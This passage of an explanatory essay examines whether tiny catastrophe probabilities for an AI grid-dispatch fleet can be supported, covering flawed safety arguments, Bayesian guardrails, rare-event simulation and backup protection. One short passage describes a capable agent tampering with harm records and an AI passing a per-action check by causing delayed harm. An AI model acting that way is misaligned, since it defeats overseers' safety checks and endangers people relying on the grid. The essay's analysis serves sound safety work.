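Testing also requires a way to judge whether each decision was dangerous. When *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisited the problem after 20 years, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now about whether the simulator and the judging program were accurate. If that program can't detect one kind of dangerous command, running a trillion tests won't reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate, although others often attributed limits such as 10⁻⁴ to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

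Certification rules mostly avoided the problem. When the two wrote in 1993, the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour excluded software faults, and the industry's software guidance called for good development practice instead of a number. They objected to requiring a very low probability and then certifying the aircraft by another, insufficient method. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports a similar tension in IEC 61508, the standard with four safety integrity levels. The standard strongly recommends statistical testing for its highest level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

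### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof seems to avoid all this waiting. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculation can give the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

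In their example, a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The total chance is then 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. The safety argument for the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall. The argument did contain an error, since it ignored the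 fact that people can only observe a past they survived. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this error.

The grid example assumes that if the safety argument is flawed, the fleet is no safer than a control room that allows one catastrophic blackout in 50 years. The table gives the overall yearly probability of such a blackout.

| Proven yearly bound | Flaw in 1 argument in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
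|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Making the proven bound a million times tighter barely changes the result, and none of the nine cases meets the 10⁻⁶ limit. With a proven bound of 10⁻⁹, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 20,000 to meet that limit.

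Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. A machine-checked proof removes most calculation errors. Such a proof wouldn't have helped the designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected the lithium-7 in the bomb, which supplied most of the energy.

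Unknown errors could make the true risk lower as well as higher. This matters when the estimated risk is 50 per cent, but when it is below one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong, a report of a one-in-a-billion risk would still only justify believing that the risk is about one in 10 million.

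The best remedy they offer is a second, independent argument that holds if the first one fails. The safety study of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider gives three such arguments. Physics suggests that the black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

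Independence is hard to achieve, though. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Two teams modelling the same grid could similarly overlook the same kind of storm.

Lottery operators can easily justify odds longer than one in a million because they can inspect the machine that produces them. AI developers can't do this yet because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, an optimisation process produces today's advanced models, and developers have no complete blueprint of the models' internal logic.

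### The worst case among plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to include uncertainty about the model in the bound itself. They keep many theories of the world, each with a weight that rises or falls as data arrive. They compare this to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which, so anyone who acts on the committee's highest estimate of harm can't underestimate the true risk.

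A committee that admitted every conceivable theory would forbid everything, so the method drops implausible ones. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if it holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose that α is smaller than δ times the starting weight of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list at every moment, and

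$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{\text{theories kept}} P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory}).$$

Suppose engineers start with three equally weighted theories about what a dispatch command might do:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Chance that the command causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| power lines fail separately | 0.90 | 10⁻⁹ |
| storms bring lines down together | 0.09 | 10⁻⁶ |
| the command triggers a hidden software fault | 0.01 | 10⁻² |

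With δ at 5 per cent, α has to be below 0.0167. At 0.016 the method drops the third theory and the bound is 10⁻⁶. But a bound with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong cannot show that the fleet meets its limit of one in a million. With δ at 10⁻⁶, α has to be below 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, so the method keeps the third theory and the bound is 10⁻². To drop that theory, the engineers would need data that cut its weight to less than one part in three million.

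The true theory must also have some weight at the start. If each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its starting weight, a true theory that takes 100 bits starts at about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With δ at 10⁻⁶, the method would then keep almost every theory anyone could write. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler version that needs only one cautious theory, the one with the highest product of weight and harm. This version requires independent samples from an unchanging source, and it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

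The data can also mislead, because a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails. A capable agent might therefore learn to interfere with the records. The method can treat a first act of tampering as harm in itself only if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

In Bengio and colleagues' example of a Markov decision process, harm depends only on the next state. An AI could therefore overload a transformer that fails a day later and still pass the check, unless the definition of harm already includes an overloaded transformer. Engineers could score each state by the risk of harm if the backup controller took over from there, as in a fixed-period bound. Like a shield's limit, the check's limit on harm probability applies to one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that at a harm probability of 0.1 per action,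 the chance of at least one harm in 25 actions is about 93 per cent.

They tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. The agent had up to 25 pulls per episode and learned about the arms as it played, while the guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a limit. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail with α close to 0 blocked nearly everything, so the agent survived but earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the bound usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50 per cent chance of causing one. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates. The setting was also unusually favourable, with only 1,024 theories, one of which was true.

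Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead consider how likely training is to produce a predictor that is dangerous even behind a guardrail. They argue that the chance is small under certain assumptions about training. They measure danger by what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would expect from the data, not by what happens in the world. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data, which is the main problem for a probability near one in a million.

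### Making the claim easier to support

Rare-event simulation reduces the computing time needed to estimate a very small probability. Suppose a blackout needs two devices to fail in the same year, each with an independent probability of 1 in 1,000. A plain simulation would need millions of runs to produce a few blackouts. Engineers can instead raise both failure probabilities to one half, so that about 250 of 1,000 runs end in a blackout, and count each one as 4 × 10⁻⁶ of a blackout to correct for the change. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶, give or take about 5 per cent.

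This method works only for causes of disaster that the engineers thought to make more common in the simulation. If a software fault also blacks out the grid once in 10,000 years, and they left it at its natural rate, it probably won't occur in 1,000 runs. The estimate would then look precise but be 100 times too low.

A proof still depends on the world model, and even a small chance of error in that model at each step can outweigh the proven bound. Littlewood and Strigini add that finding a mistake in a proof doesn't show whether the real failure rate is high or low. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Such a record would give regulators a first estimate of the flaw probability in the table above. Littlewood and Strigini also suggested treating a proof as evidence that a program has no faults. If engineers can justify 99.9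 per cent confidence that a simple shutdown program has none, the chance that a fault ever makes it fail is at most 0.1 per cent, however long it runs. Few people would claim that much confidence for a large AI model.

Operators can also add separate protection so that the AI itself doesn't have to meet the very small probability. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s didn't allow claims of better than a 10⁻⁴ chance of failure per demand for safety-critical software, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection. On the grid, the fleet might be allowed to cause one dangerous overload a year, with simple relays that fail to contain at most one overload in a million. Three years of operation would give a rough check of the first figure. If engineers can test a relay once a second, the three million clean tests needed for a similar check of the second would take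 35 days. Bench tests don't cover storms or wrong settings, so the relay figure would still need a margin, but engineers understand relays much better than they understand the AI.

The remaining option is to claim less. If 50 similar grids each ran the fleet for three years without a catastrophe, the 150 clean fleet-years would support a yearly limit of about 1 in 50, the same rate assumed for the control room. Littlewood and Strigini think it reasonable to set looser requirements early in a system's life, because people then decide openly how much risk is acceptable. A guarantee can also avoid stating a probability. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain, and proves that the agent's own optimising policy won't trigger any given simple event until a mentor has triggered it. If the event is a blackout and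 the mentors are human dispatchers, the guarantee ends the first time a dispatcher causes one. The agent also relies on a universal prior that still lacks a computable approximation.

### Signs of a decorative number

Some probabilities are too small for any evidence to support. Physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of a study of the risk, spoke at a conference of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. His published study makes a much better case for the collider's safety without giving a probability. A regulator who hears such a figure can ask how the evidence would have differed if the figure had been 10⁻²⁰.

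It is also a bad sign if the engineers report the proven bound as the probability of catastrophe without allowing for a possible flaw in the argument. Another bad sign is a figure calculated by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, unless someone has tested the later safeguards in situations where the earlier ones fail.

The most useful check, which Ord and colleagues also recommend, is to compare the model's predictions with events that happen often enough to count. The model that gives a catastrophe a probability of 10⁻⁶ should also predict how many minor overloads the grid has in a year. If it predicts two and the operators record nine, the chance of nine or more under the model is about 1 in 4,000, and its figure for catastrophes is untrustworthy.

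When a result is just under the limit, the regulator should check the earlier drafts. If the first proof gave 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the final one gives 9 × 10⁻⁷, the engineers should be able to say what change made the fleet safer. If they only changed an assumption, the regulator should ask what evidence led them to change it. It is also a problem if the developer replaces the AI model and the figure stays at 9 × 10⁻⁷ because nobody has recalculated it.

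Finally, the regulator can ask the operators which observation would make them switch the fleet off. If they can name one, such as a third dangerous overload in a year, the probability is connected to something they can measure.
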